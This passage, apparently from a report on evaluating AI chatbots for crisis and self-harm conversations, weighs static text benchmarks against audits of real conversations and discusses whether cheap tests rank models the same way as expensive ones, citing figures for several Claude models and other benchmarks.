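Asking permission after the conversation, separately for research and commercial use, would make consent more meaningful, but the data would be less representative because people who left abruptly or needed an ambulance would rarely be asked. The Ash audit has the same weakness because it includes only users who opted in.

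### The case for static text tests

Given these obstacles, static text tests have advantages. They are easier to score in large numbers. Stamatis and colleagues scored 24,000 replies for one of their four benchmarks, while the psychologists in the audit couldn't keep up with a few hundred flagged conversations a month. Static tests also don't require callers' private conversations, and researchers can give exactly the same items to later models. Researchers can run them before a model is released, whereas an audit finds a dangerous reply only after someone has received it.

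Text-only benchmarks are good at exposing gross failures. In *DistressBench*, Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognising a crisis, compared with 93.3% for the best model. We don't need simulated users or voice recordings to conclude that a model which overlooks disclosures so often shouldn't talk to people in crisis.

The advantage fades as models improve and developers learn the test. Once every model scores near 100%, as on SimpleSafetyTests, the scores no longer help anyone choose between them. Morrin and colleagues add that a fixed set of prompts loses its value if developers train on it. *DistressBench* keeps half of its conversations private to try to prevent this.

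A cheap test could be enough for choosing a model if it ranked models in the same order as more expensive ones. The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic, which published results in late 2025 for its Claude models on three tests about suicide and self-harm. The first test used single messages, and the second used conversations of several turns. In the third, the model continued real conversations that users had shared as feedback, some of which older models had handled badly. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately. For the first test, it includes only the clearly risky messages.

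| Model | Single messages | Several turns | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The oldest model, Opus 4.1, came last on all three tests, so the single-message test did give some information about how the models differ. But Opus 4.1 was only 1.4 points behind Opus 4.5 on single messages, compared with 55 points on real conversations. The single-message test also failed to separate the two newer models, which were 18 points apart on real conversations. Three models from one developer are very little evidence about rankings, since the same model would come last on all three tests one time in nine by chance.

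The third test is partly static because the earlier conversation is fixed in advance. Its results suggest that a static test can distinguish well between models if it starts from a difficult point in a real conversation. Such a test would still need users' permission, and it would not show how often a model lets a conversation reach that point.

Other evidence is mixed. In *CompanionSafe*, the ranking of the models changed little as simulated conversations grew longer. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), which tests 22 models on general dialogue, some kinds of multi-turn task ranked the models quite differently from others, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.64. Small changes to the wording of a simple test can also change the ranking. In *Beyond Simulations*, adding the words "This is for a presentation" moved Kimi K2 from fifth to last of seven models on self-harm prompts.

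Differences between models can shrink when real people use them. *ChatBench* (2025) compares models answering general questions alone with people answering them with a model's help. A gap of 25 percentage points between two models fell to 5 in one of the conditions with people. With a gap that small, someone choosing between the two might reasonably decide that the better model isn't worth a higher price.

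None of these studies compares a crisis benchmark's ranking of models with a ranking based on what happened to users. *DistressBench* does not claim that its scores track real-world harm. It is plausible that crisis benchmarks rank models correctly when the models differ widely, but so far this is largely untested for models that are similar.
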